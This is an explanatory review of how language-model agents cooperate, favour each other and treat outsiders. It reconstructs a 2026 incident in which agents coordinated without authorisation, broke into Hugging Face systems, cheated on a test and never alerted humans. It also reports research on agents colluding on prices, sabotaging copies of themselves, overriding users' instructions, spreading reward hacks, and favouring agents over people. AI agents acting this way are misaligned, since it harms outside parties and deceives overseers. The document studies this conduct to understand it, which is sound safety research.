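Language-model agents sometimes help one another at outsiders' expense, but the public evidence doesn't show that training them to collaborate is the cause. In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI meant to work alone worked together to attack another company's systems, and some risked their own results to help the rest. OpenAI has not published how it rewarded these agents in training. In controlled tests, copies of a single model have sabotaged each other when their tasks conflicted, and agents with no shared reward have colluded.

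### How language models learn to work in groups

A language-model agent works on a task in steps, writing text, running programs and reading the results. Developers increasingly divide large tasks among several agents, which are often copies of one model. In a common arrangement, one agent, called the orchestrator, splits up the task, gives the pieces to subagents and combines what they return.

To train such a group by reinforcement learning, the developer has to decide which agents get credit for the result. One option is to give the whole group a single score. Suppose five agents each submit an answer, and every agent's reward is the number of correct answers among the five. Each has a 10% chance of succeeding alone, so the expected reward is 0.5. Now suppose one agent runs an experiment instead of answering, and its findings raise the other four agents' chances to 20%. The expected reward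 rises to 0.8, so training reinforces helping. If each agent were rewarded only for its own answer, the helper's expected reward would fall from 0.1 to zero, and training would discourage helping.

Another option is to score only the orchestrator's final answer and give its helpers the same score. A helper then has no separately scored answer to sacrifice. It usually scores highest by doing its assigned work, so this scheme can teach agents to follow assignments from other agents without teaching them to care how those agents fare. Some published methods, however, train only the orchestrator.

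Neither score includes effects on anyone outside the group, such as the owner of a server the agents use. But a language model's conduct also depends on the vast amount of human writing it learned from and on the separate training developers usually give it in refusing harmful requests. Its treatment of outsiders is therefore harder to predict from the reward than that of an agent that starts from a random network.

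OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the company trains groups of agents that communicate while working on the same task. In part of its training, models can delegate work to other agents. The post doesn't state whether those agents share a score, receive the delegating model's score or are rewarded in some other way.

Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, notes that public information shows only the training of subagents, and expects developers to move on to more complex group training. He warns that fully cooperative training may make agents too ready to drop their own task for one that a group assigns, and that rewarding agents according to their contribution gives them a reason to exaggerate it, or to hide their work so that others can't claim it.

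Training agents to compete can harm outsiders more directly. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, it lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which models run rival businesses. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to this training and to training specific to business tasks. When it left out both for Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. This is unusually good evidence that training a model to deal with other agents can change how it treats customers and rivals, though the training was for competition rather than teamwork.

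### The July 2026 incident

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a very difficult cybersecurity test. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened over the next few days in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

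About 1,200 agents found one another on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up work, asked each other for help and developed rules for managing shared resources. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most were looking for something there that would help them pass the test, whether legitimately or by cheating.

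An internal OpenAI research model drove most of the attack, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model, also took part. The agents ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. When OpenAI later tested how often a model compromised computer systems during ExploitGym, adding the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. The agents' circumstances therefore had a very large effect on whether they acted on any tendencies they had picked up in training.

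Hugging Face was the main victim. The agents ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. On the way, they took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. OpenAI's agents also broke into its own research systems, and it had to delay training while it investigated. OpenAI reports that its customers' data was not affected.

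The attack hurt outsiders and gained the agents almost nothing. The agents got information, tools and computing power from one another, but OpenAI found that the attack did not improve their test scores. Many of them had misjudged how the test was marked and spent days pursuing something they didn't need.

The agents were much more considerate toward each other than toward Hugging Face. They shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, waited when another agent asked them to, and apologised for false alarms. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free riding. None of the agents alerted a human, and only a few considered it.

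Some agents did show concern for outsiders. One proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and another vetoed this as manipulation of a real person. An agent that could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines held back because of "huge ethical risks", though it kept using the access it had improperly obtained. A few refused to join the attack. But of 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined.

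### How much did the agents sacrifice?

Some agents risked failing their own task to obtain information for the others. Some of them volunteered, and others were approached by agents whose job was to recruit colleagues for an experiment that might end their run. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that its sacrifice would "save hundreds".

However, many of these agents had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their computing budget, or that expected to be disqualified because they had already seen a forbidden answer. One such agent still had a very large budget and hesitated before concluding, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

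In the earlier example with five agents, the helper gives up its own 10% chance of success to raise each of the other four agents' chances by 10 percentage points, which adds 0.4 correct answers on average. If it values another agent's success at w times its own, it should help when 0.4w is more than 0.1, which means w must be more than 0.25. If its own chance is only 1%, w must be more than 0.025. If it is certain to fail, it should help if it cares about the others at all.

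Sacrifices by agents that thought they had already failed are therefore weak evidence of devotion to the group. The most informative cases involve agents that still expected to pass. One such agent cared about the group but didn't put it first. It prepared an experiment that would have informed the others, then cancelled it shortly before submitting its answer because the likely benefit was too small to justify the risk to its own result.

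### Did group training cause it?

During training, OpenAI found rare cases of agents finding ways to collaborate without any tools for teamwork. It believes this began when a habit learned in multi-agent training, where teamwork was authorised, spread to settings where agents were supposed to work alone. The rate of such communication between agents rose over one of the training runs that contributed to the internal model.

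This claim is about where the unauthorised collaboration came from, not why agents made sacrifices. Anderson goes somewhat further, writing that OpenAI believes subagent training played an important role in making agents defer to one another, but OpenAI's post doesn't single out subagent training.

Training on a shared group score would explain much of the agents' behaviour. It would have rewarded them for seeking each other out, sharing information and giving up one agent's poor chance of success to improve the better chances of several others. It would also explain why some agents kept helping when this could no longer improve the result of their own task. Scores in ExploitGym were not shared, but agents can keep a habit after the reward for it has gone. The prosocial agents in Melting Pot, for example, benefited strangers whose earnings had never counted in their reward.

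But this explanation depends on a reward scheme that OpenAI has not described, and the behaviour is also possible without one. According to OpenAI, unauthorised communication often began when an agent left a note in an outside system as its own memory aid and other agents then came across it. An agent that solves its task with the help of such a note earns more reward for itself, so individual rewards could have reinforced looking for messages. They don't so easily explain why agents wrote messages that helped only others.

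Evidence about training at other companies does little to settle the question. Anderson reports that during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs and used accounts that other agents had created. The model also pressured a real maintainer of open-source software to accept malicious code. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains subagents much as OpenAI does, but this is unconfirmed. If it does, the two incidents may have a common cause in training, but if it doesn't, this kind of cooperation can arise without group training.

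### Obedience and kinship

Agents may also have helped because another agent told them to. A helper trained on its orchestrator's score learns that instructions it finds in its surroundings are usually worth following, and may not check who wrote them. One agent in the incident recognised that it should not do unauthorised harm and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, which the first treated as authorisation to carry on. OpenAI has since started building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

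Wijk and colleagues had a language model examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model could tag an agent with more than one motive. It tagged 97 as wanting information about how the test was marked, 25 as acting on an assignment from another agent, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. The investigators did not have time to check the tags carefully, so the exact numbers don't mean much, but obedience seems to have been common without being the main reason for joining.

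Agents started the earliest risky experiments on their own initiative and described them as altruistic, so obedience doesn't explain those either. Obedience better explains the later experiments, which came after a few coordinators had begun assigning work and sending out recruiters. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to a single coordinator.

An agent loyal to its teammates would presumably refuse a stranger who asked it to harm them, but a merely obedient agent might follow any message that looked like an assignment, including one from a hostile stranger. The agents' cooperation in July could have come from this kind of obedience rather than favouritism, since nearly all the messages they saw came from other agents in the same position.

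Another idea is that the agents cooperated because they were copies of each other. In biology, a gene for self-sacrifice can spread if it helps enough relatives that carry the same gene. The condition, known as Hamilton's rule, is

r · b > c

Here c is how much the helper loses, b is how much the relative gains, and r is how closely the two are related. Copies of a model have identical networks, so r would be 1, and any sacrifice would be worthwhile if the other copies gained more than the helper lost.

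The analogy fails if each agent is rewarded separately, because being copies doesn't by itself give agents an incentive to help each other. When agent A helps agent B and only B is rewarded, the learning algorithm reinforces what B did, such as asking for help. A's decision to help earned nothing, so the algorithm makes it less likely in future. Helping is reinforced only if A also receives credit for B's success, which is a group reward.

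The July group included two different models, and neither was reported to favour its own copies. This is some evidence against the idea that copies might cooperate because they think alike, or because models from the same developer recognise each other's style. Anthropic's experiments, described below, are stronger evidence against it, because identical copies readily turned on each other.

### Impossible tasks and imitation

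The difficulty of the test explains much of what the agents were trying to do. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and some used riskier methods the longer they worked.

The agents had also learned to cheat. OpenAI found that attempts to get around a task's rules became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the internal model, and that training had reinforced them. An agent that faced an impossible task, tended to persist and had cheated successfully before had good reason to look for outside help. Hundreds of agents faced the same obstacle, so a trick that worked for one would probably work for all. They could therefore cooperate out of self-interest, without caring about each other.

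This explanation fits the attack on Hugging Face better than it fits the sacrifices. An agent whose only goal is to pass its own test has no reason to end its run for someone else's benefit. But if it already expects to fail, it loses nothing by helping, and even a very weak motive of another kind could be enough to make it help.

Imitation may be one such motive. An agent in the incident acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this kind of influence in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and six leading models. Each agent had to write code that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and could be passed only with a forbidden trick. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed that faulty test, or report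 the fault.

Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone. Agents in teams could see a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

These experiments gave the agents no group reward, and the models did not learn during them. So bad conduct can spread through a group that is not being rewarded as a team. But the models may have had some group training before their release, and Vaid's experiments can't show whether that made them more easily influenced.

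The agents don't seem to have copied cheats out of loyalty, either; they copied them partly because the cheats worked. In one experiment, showing agents a working cheat from an unnamed source raised the number that cheated from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and naming an accepted teammate as the source made no difference. In another, all 84 agents copied a cheat presented as a teammate's, but 72 of 84 also copied it when it was presented as their own earlier attempt.

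Peers could also spread good conduct. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning from an honest agent and 2 after two. Warnings worked much less well once the cheat had been accepted. Not every model had this weakness. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

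Imitation would help explain why agents joined the July attack so quickly after it began. But Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Agents inclined to join were therefore overrepresented among those that saw others attacking. Vaid avoided this problem by choosing at random what the agents saw. However, copying a cheat benefits the copier, so we can't learn anything about sacrifice from his results.

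These explanations fit together fairly well. Impossible tasks and learned cheating gave the agents a shared aim, imitation and obedience led more of them to join the attack, and some form of group training may have taught them to look for partners. The sacrifices are the behaviour that a shared score would explain best, but many were too small to show that OpenAI used one.

### Copies with conflicting tasks

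Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment on copies of a model with conflicting goals. Three copies had to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. At first, none knew about the others. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times with each of several Claude models, watching for four hours each time.

All the models soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging one another. They locked each other out of the system, shut down each other's programs and disguised their own. The agents did not treat one another as teammates even though their networks were identical, apparently because their goals conflicted or because each at first mistook the others for enemies.

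How the conflict ended varied greatly between models. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent forcing the others out or never reached a settlement. But a truce didn't always mean good behaviour throughout, because in some runs Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 first won by force and then reversed what it had done.

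In many of the truces, the agents explained their conflicting instructions, removed the harmful programs and asked a human to step in. In several runs with Mythos 5, they instead held a contest to see which programming language performed best. The agent using Rust looked for criteria that would appear neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

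Those users are outsiders to the agreement. At least two of the three had to be disappointed, but the agents chose which two without asking. An observer who looked only at relations between the agents would count this as a success. The users might have preferred to hear about the conflict before the agents settled it.

Other experiments in the same series also suggest that copies don't cooperate automatically. Because the agents reasoned alike, they made the same damaging choice at the same time. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced everyone's reward. In another experiment, agents competed for space in a queue with limited capacity, and in one run they sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

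Anthropic also tested how readily agents trust their peers. An agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have worked out which scout was unreliable. When that scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, but the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Misplaced trust in other agents is common enough that obedience plausibly played a part in the July incident, at least for weaker models.

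### Colluding on prices

Agents can favour each other over customers simply because doing so is profitable. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, an economic model in which sellers offer the same product and compete on price. Each agent tried to maximise its own profit, and all paid the same wholesale price.

In the textbook version, buyers choose the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost. If the product costs 10 and the sellers instead agree to charge 15, customers pay about 5 more for each item. Any one seller could still gain for a while by charging 14, so the agreement lasts only if the sellers expect undercutting to start a price war.

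When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One argued that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list. Matching prices alone doesn't prove collusion, since competing sellers may also end up at the same price. Anthropic treats the matching as collusion but doesn't report how far the prices were above cost or how much customers lost.

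Each agent served its own interest, without a team reward, and cooperating with the other sellers was the most profitable way to do so. An agent would presumably leave this kind of cartel if undercutting became more profitable, even though the cooperation looks like loyalty from the customer's side. Training agents to value each other's profits would remove that incentive to undercut, and so could make collusion more stable.

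### Language models among unfamiliar partners

The direct way to test whether group training creates favouritism is to train language models together and then pair them with partners from outside the group. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* came close to this, but it used only partners that were ready to cooperate, so it provides little evidence about favouritism. Developers' own safety reports contain few such tests. Anderson found that Vending Bench Arena was the only evaluation in them with several agents, apart from some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5.

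A larger test with strangers was a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference, described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025). Twenty-five teams submitted agents for situations played out in text, in which merchants haggled over fruit, workers decided whether to strike, and two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders. As in Melting Pot, the agents joined unfamiliar partners.

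The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five did significantly better than a simple "rational" agent the organisers used for comparison. Persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario called for them.

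Smith and colleagues chose most of the scenarios so that agents could do well only by finding gains for both sides. A high score is therefore better evidence of good conduct than in the Melting Pot contest, where exploiting strangers could raise an agent's score. But Smith and colleagues didn't compare how the same agents treated familiar and unfamiliar partners, so a low score can't be attributed to favouritism. Some participants reported that their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, which suggests that the agents were also too closely fitted to those scenarios.

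The agents also had not learned to work as a group. All of them used Gemma 2, a small model from 2024, and the entrants wrote only the program that managed its memory and prompts. Smith and colleagues attribute many failures to the model itself, which sometimes lost track of its goal or produced irrelevant text. Current models are far more capable, so the scores are weak evidence of how well those models would do.

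### Favouring agents that seem similar

Language models can favour a group without being trained as a team, much as the red and blue agents trained from scratch preferred their own colour. Their training text includes many examples of people favouring their own group, and the models can reproduce this pattern when a prompt specifies who belongs to which group.

Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, gave models personas, which are short descriptions of a person to imitate. An agent first answered a question correctly on its own. It then heard from two peers, one with a similar persona and one with a different persona, each arguing for a different wrong answer. The researchers measured bias as

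bias = rate of adopting the similar peer's wrong answer − rate of adopting the different peer's wrong answer

All three models tested (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B) favoured the peer more like themselves, and the bias grew as the gap in similarity widened. It nearly disappeared when the peers' personas were hidden. In a version where one peer was right, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 largely ignored correct answers from the peer unlike themselves.

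This bias would be a serious fault in a team that needed outside advice. But the models were playing characters, and may have trusted people like their characters more because that made the role-play convincing. The experiment also used fairly old models, and its groups were created by a prompt, not by shared training. Instructing the models to judge arguments only on their merits reduced the bias more than the two other remedies tested.

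### When the outsiders are human

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would put other agents ahead of people. They adapted a classic social psychology experiment in which participants belong to arbitrary groups and divide points between two others. In their version, 64 agents repeatedly chose one of 13 ways to divide the points. In one set of choices, option 7 gave both recipients 12 points, while option 1 gave 18 to the first and 6 to the second.

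When both groups consisted of agents and one recipient came from each, the average choice in this set was 4.17, close to option 4, which gives 15 points to the member of the agent's own group and 9 to the outsider. When both recipients belonged to the same group, the average was close to option 7, which splits the points evenly. The groups had no history or shared reward, so the group label alone produced the favouritism.

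The researchers then told the agents that everyone in the other group was human. The average choice moved to 6.72, and the difference from an even-handed baseline was no longer significant. The same happened in two other sets of choices with different costs. In this experiment, agents treated outsiders they believed to be people fairly, but not those they believed to be other agents.

This protection depended on the agents believing that the others were human. The bias returned when Wang, Gu and colleagues tampered with the agents' stored information to make them doubt this. In the strongest version of the tampering, the average choice fell to 2.88, further from an even split than when the outsiders were openly agents. Securing the stored information about who was human restored fair choices.

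No people took part and the points had no value, so the experiment shows only how agents divide imaginary rewards when told that someone is human. It still suggests a practical problem, because agents often deal with people through files, accounts and servers, where it is less obvious that a person is involved. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were reluctant to email a dataset's owner, whom they recognised as a real person, but less reluctant to break into machines that real people owned and relied on.

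## Can agents cooperate with outsiders without being exploited by them?

Agents can avoid most exploitation if they cooperate with an outsider only as long as the outsider cooperates too. Several methods now train agents to do this, mostly in two-player games. But conditional cooperation protects the agents more than it protects outsiders, and it does little for a bystander who has nothing to offer the agents. Bystanders benefit more when the agents' objective includes bystanders' welfare, though this can make the agents easier to exploit.

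### Tit-for-tat for long games

The best-known form of conditional cooperation is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma and then copies the partner's last move. It is hard to apply to a game like Coins, where no single move counts as defection and defecting may take many ordinary steps. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) adapts tit-for-tat to such games.

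Their agent first learns two policies through self-play. It learns a cooperative policy from the sum of both players' rewards, which is an ordinary team reward, and a selfish policy from its own reward. It starts each game with the cooperative policy and then does the following:

1. It compares each of the partner's moves with the move the cooperative policy would have made in the partner's place.
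2. If they differ, it simulates the game from both moves, assuming that everyone cooperates afterwards. The difference in the partner's reward is what the partner gained by deviating.
3. It adds this gain to a running total.
4. When the total passes a threshold, it plays selfishly for k turns, long enough to cost the partner more than it gained. It then resets the total and cooperates again.

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a partner that defects against a cooperator gains 2 points (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection that follows (1 instead of 3). One round of punishment cancels the gain, so it takes two to make defection unprofitable. A partner that keeps defecting anyway gets 5, 1 and 1 in every three rounds, an average of 2.33, compared with 3 for cooperating. The agent averages 0.67, less than the 1 it would get by always defecting, because it keeps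 giving the partner another chance. Longer punishments would reduce this loss but do more damage when the agent has misjudged its partner.

Lerer and Peysakhovich compared four strategies in Coins:

| Strategy | Return with a copy of itself | Return against a selfish player, compared with playing selfishly | Partner's gain from always cooperating instead of playing selfishly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
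| Always selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Selfish forever after any deviation | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| Conditional cooperation | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Conditional cooperation kept most of the benefit of cooperating and avoided most of the exploitation. It was the only strategy that made cooperation the better choice for the partner. A selfish learner learned to cooperate with the conditional agent but to exploit the unconditional cooperator. The unforgiving strategy did no better than pure selfishness because it mistook harmless differences in how the partner moved for betrayal.

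To use this method, the agent must see its partner's moves and know the partner's rewards well enough to simulate them. The partner must also have the same idea of cooperation, because Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that any two cooperative policies work together and divide the gains in the same way.

Outside simple games, agents often disagree about what counts as cooperation. Suppose two companies' agents must split a cost, and one thinks equal shares are fair while the other wants shares based on company size. Each may see the other's proposal as defection and punish it. An agent that accepts any reasonable standard avoids this conflict, but an outsider can then pick whichever standard benefits it most. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* describes this kind of tension as a trade-off between exploitability and the robustness of cooperation.

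### Cooperating without seeing the partner's reward

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, removed the need to know the partner's rewards. Their agent learns a function Q, which estimates how much reward will follow from a pair of actions, and a model that predicts how the partner will respond to each of its own actions. It then values an action as

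Q(own action, partner's action) + α · Q(partner's predicted response, own action)

The second term estimates what the outcome would be worth to the agent if it were in the partner's place, and α sets how much weight that estimate gets. This works only if both players have the same actions and broadly the same incentives, though the exact payoffs can differ.

The agent also learns a hostile policy by subtracting the second term instead of adding it. It switches to this policy for a fixed number of steps when the partner's moves have been worth much less to the agent than a cooperative partner's would have.

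Without the hostile policy, the agent was easy to exploit. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a selfish learner, it earned 0.7 per round and the learner earned 3.7. When the agent could switch to the hostile policy, the two earned a combined 5.99 per round out of a possible 6, compared with a combined 2 for two selfish learners.

Punishment helped less in a small river-cleaning game, where coordination was the main difficulty. Total reward was 14 for two selfish learners, 16 for a selfish learner paired with the switching agent, and 18 for one paired with the always-cooperative agent, though these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The switching agent tried to disable its partner with a beam about 60,000 times during training, roughly twice as often as the always-cooperative agent. Its punishment policy is trained to reduce the partner's reward, so an outsider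 punished by mistake could lose a lot of reward.

### Language models that retaliate

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* applied Advantage Alignment to a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent would expect on average. Ordinary training reinforces an action according to the agent's own advantage, whereas Advantage Alignment uses

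own advantage + β · (sum of own recent advantages) · (partner's advantage)

Here β is a positive number that sets the strength of the added term, and recent advantages count for more than older ones. Training reinforces actions that help the partner when things have been going well for the agent, and actions that hurt the partner when things have been going badly, because the sum is then negative. The agent therefore learns to return good and bad treatment. It needs the partner's rewards only during training.

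In Trust-and-Split, two players divide coins that are worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other. Each player knows only part of the information needed to work out who values them more. They exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. They do best overall if they are honest and give all the coins to the player who values them more, taking turns as the values change. These are the average rewards per round:

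| Agent trained with | Partner trained with | Agent | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed rewards | Summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed rewards | Own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

A selfish partner loses nothing by exploiting an agent trained on summed rewards. An Advantage Alignment agent retaliates, so its partner does better by cooperating (37.1) than by being selfish (30.0). Retaliation also nearly eliminates the agent's own losses from exploitation.

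However, unconditionally cooperative partners earned 37.1 with the Advantage Alignment agents, compared with 49.9 with agents like themselves. These partners never retaliate, and the Advantage Alignment agents exploited this somewhat. A trusting person could be exploited in the same way. Part of the gap comes from unreliable training, since two of the eight runs produced greedy agents.

The researchers then trained new selfish agents against fixed opponents. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to use little reasoning, the new agent learned to take most of the reward, sometimes by lying about which player valued the coins more. Against the Advantage Alignment agents, it learned to cooperate. The method has not yet worked beyond the Qwen 2.5 family. When the researchers tried it on Olmo 3 with the same settings, the model was producing garbled text by the end of all three runs.

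### Uncertainty about who cares for whom

Agents can also learn reciprocity without a special learning rule if their training makes them unsure whose interests they share. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, gave the agents new random relationships in every training game. The method splits the agents into random groups, which may contain a single agent, and draws a random number between 0 and 1 for how much each agent values each member of its group, including itself. It then scales each agent's numbers to add up to 1.

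For example, suppose A and B form a group and C is alone. If A draws 0.6 for itself and 0.3 for B, its weights become 0.67 and 0.33. If B draws 0.6 for A and 0.2 for itself, its weights become 0.75 and 0.25:

| | A's earnings | B's earnings | C's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in A's reward | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Weight in B's reward | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Weight in C's reward | 0 | 0 | 1 |

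Each agent sees only a copy of this table with random errors, and the typical size of the error is drawn separately for every agent and every entry. Each agent knows how unreliable its own information is. For example, agent A might have a good idea of how much agent B values it, while B knows almost nothing about A.

An agent that doesn't know whether its partner shares its interests has to judge by what the partner does. Copying the partner's choice to cooperate or defect is then a good policy, because a partner that cooperates probably shares the agent's interests and one that defects probably doesn't. If all the agents knew who shared their interests, they could decide how to act without watching each other.

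Baker tested the agents in ordinary games, where each agent was rewarded only for its own results, with no uncertainty about whose reward counted. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained only on their own reward always defected. Agents trained with uncertain relationships cooperated with each other, and they defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

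Under uncertainty, agents that saw the same errors in their information learned to defect. When they saw different errors but had equally reliable information, they cooperated, though they were less likely to punish a defector. Designers usually set up team rewards so that groups share reward equally and everyone knows the relationships, and reciprocity never appeared under those conditions.

In another version, three agents took turns playing in pairs while the third watched. An agent that had only watched usually treated a stranger as the stranger had treated others, so it had learned to use something like reputation. This behavior was much less reliable than direct reciprocity and required training against older versions of the agents.

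### What happened to those left out

The same training also led agents to form teams. In a five-player game called Prisoner's Buddy, each agent picks a partner or sits out. Two agents that pick each other get 2 points each. An agent whose choice isn't returned loses 2, and the agent it picked gains 1. Because there are five players, at least one is always left without a partner. Selfishly trained agents formed no teams, while Baker's agents formed pairs that usually lasted for the rest of the game.

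Being left out is much worse in Oasis, a survival game for three agents with only enough food for two. Agents lose health at every step, regain it by eating, and can attack each other. An agent that dies loses 100 points and has to wait at the edge of the map for 100 steps. In groups of Baker's agents, two often joined forces against the third, which suffered up to 90% of the deaths in a game. Among selfishly trained agents, deaths were spread fairly evenly.

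Baker's agents died less often overall and earned more on average, so they would score better in an evaluation based on averages. Baker doesn't report whether the excluded agent died more often than it would have in a selfish group, and the food shortage meant that some agent had to go without. But nobody had assigned these teams, and the agents shared no reward during the test. Training that teaches agents to be loyal to proven partners can therefore create outsiders even when the designer hasn't defined a team.

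### Mixing selfish and generous agents

Training a population with different social value orientations is another way to expose agents to varied behaviour. In their 2020 experiments, McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five for each game. In some populations all agents had the same target orientation, and in others the targets varied around an average.

The mixed populations shared rewards more widely. In the apple-harvesting game, the median return was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, the medians were 14.4 and 4.2. McKee and colleagues use the median as a sign of how general the agents' skills are, because it stays low when a few specialists earn nearly everything. Rewards were concentrated this way in uniformly altruistic populations, whose equality score in the harvesting game was 0.29 out of 1, compared with 0.76 for mixed populations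 with an average angle of 75°.

This is weak evidence that mixing helps agents deal with outsiders, because the study tested agents only with members of their own population. The comparison between mixed and uniform populations is also uneven, since a third of the uniform populations were completely selfish, while every mixed population had an average angle of at least 15°. The mixed populations did best at 75°, where there was no uniform population to compare them with. At 45°, where there were both kinds, the mixed populations collected somewhat more in the harvesting game (764 compared with 666), and both kinds earned almost nothing in Cleanup.

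Madhushani and colleagues trained a selfish agent with a mixed set of fixed partners, ranging from slightly competitive to strongly prosocial, and then tested it with unfamiliar partners from Melting Pot. In the stag hunt, it learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, and it scored 0.88, compared with 0.86 for an agent trained with selfish partners. In Chicken, it learned to defect against cooperative partners and give way to aggressive ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, it always defected and scored 0.74, compared with 0.78 for the agent trained with selfish partners.

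The prisoner's dilemma result occurred because the practice partners either cooperated or defected regardless of what the agent did, so the agent lost nothing by defecting. Training with a variety of partners doesn't teach reciprocity unless some of them respond to how the agent treats them.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* supports this. Its agents learned to cooperate by playing half their games with another learner and half with fixed strategies drawn at random. Each strategy had its own chance of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round, so many of them reacted to what the agent did. The agents learned to infer what kind of partner they had and adapt to it. When the researchers told them at the start whom they were facing, they defected against each other. Not knowing the partner's identity helped them cooperate, as in Baker's experiments.

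This cooperation developed from extortion. An agent that adapts to its partner is vulnerable because the partner can reward it just enough to keep it cooperating, while taking the larger share. When the researchers trained new agents against a frozen adaptive agent, the new agents learned to extort it. Two extortionate agents then pushed each other into cooperating. An outsider that adapts but can't put pressure on its partner in return might keep getting the smaller share.

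### Putting outsiders in the objective

Reciprocity gives an agent no reason to avoid harming someone who can't affect its reward. A more direct approach is to include that person's welfare in what the agent maximises. *Be Considerate* (2021) proposes that agents consider the future welfare and agency (continued ability to act) of others, including other agents and passive processes such as waterways. Some earlier methods for limiting side effects considered only how an action would affect the agent's own future abilities, which protects others only when their interests coincide with the agent's.

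In the simplest version, the agent's objective is

own reward + λ · (mean reward of the others)

*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) uses this form to describe how altruistic an agent is. A λ of 0 corresponds to a social value orientation of 0°, and a λ of 1 to 45°. A negative λ means the agent wants others to do badly.

Suppose a team of warehouse robots can leave a pallet in an aisle or take it to a side bay. Using the aisle is faster, but it stops a human worker from getting through:

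| Where the pallet goes | Team's reward | Worker's reward | Total with λ = 0.2 | Total with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Side bay | 8 | 6 | 9.2 | 11 |

When the robots use the side bay, the team loses 2 points and the worker gains 6, so the robots choose it only if λ is above one third.

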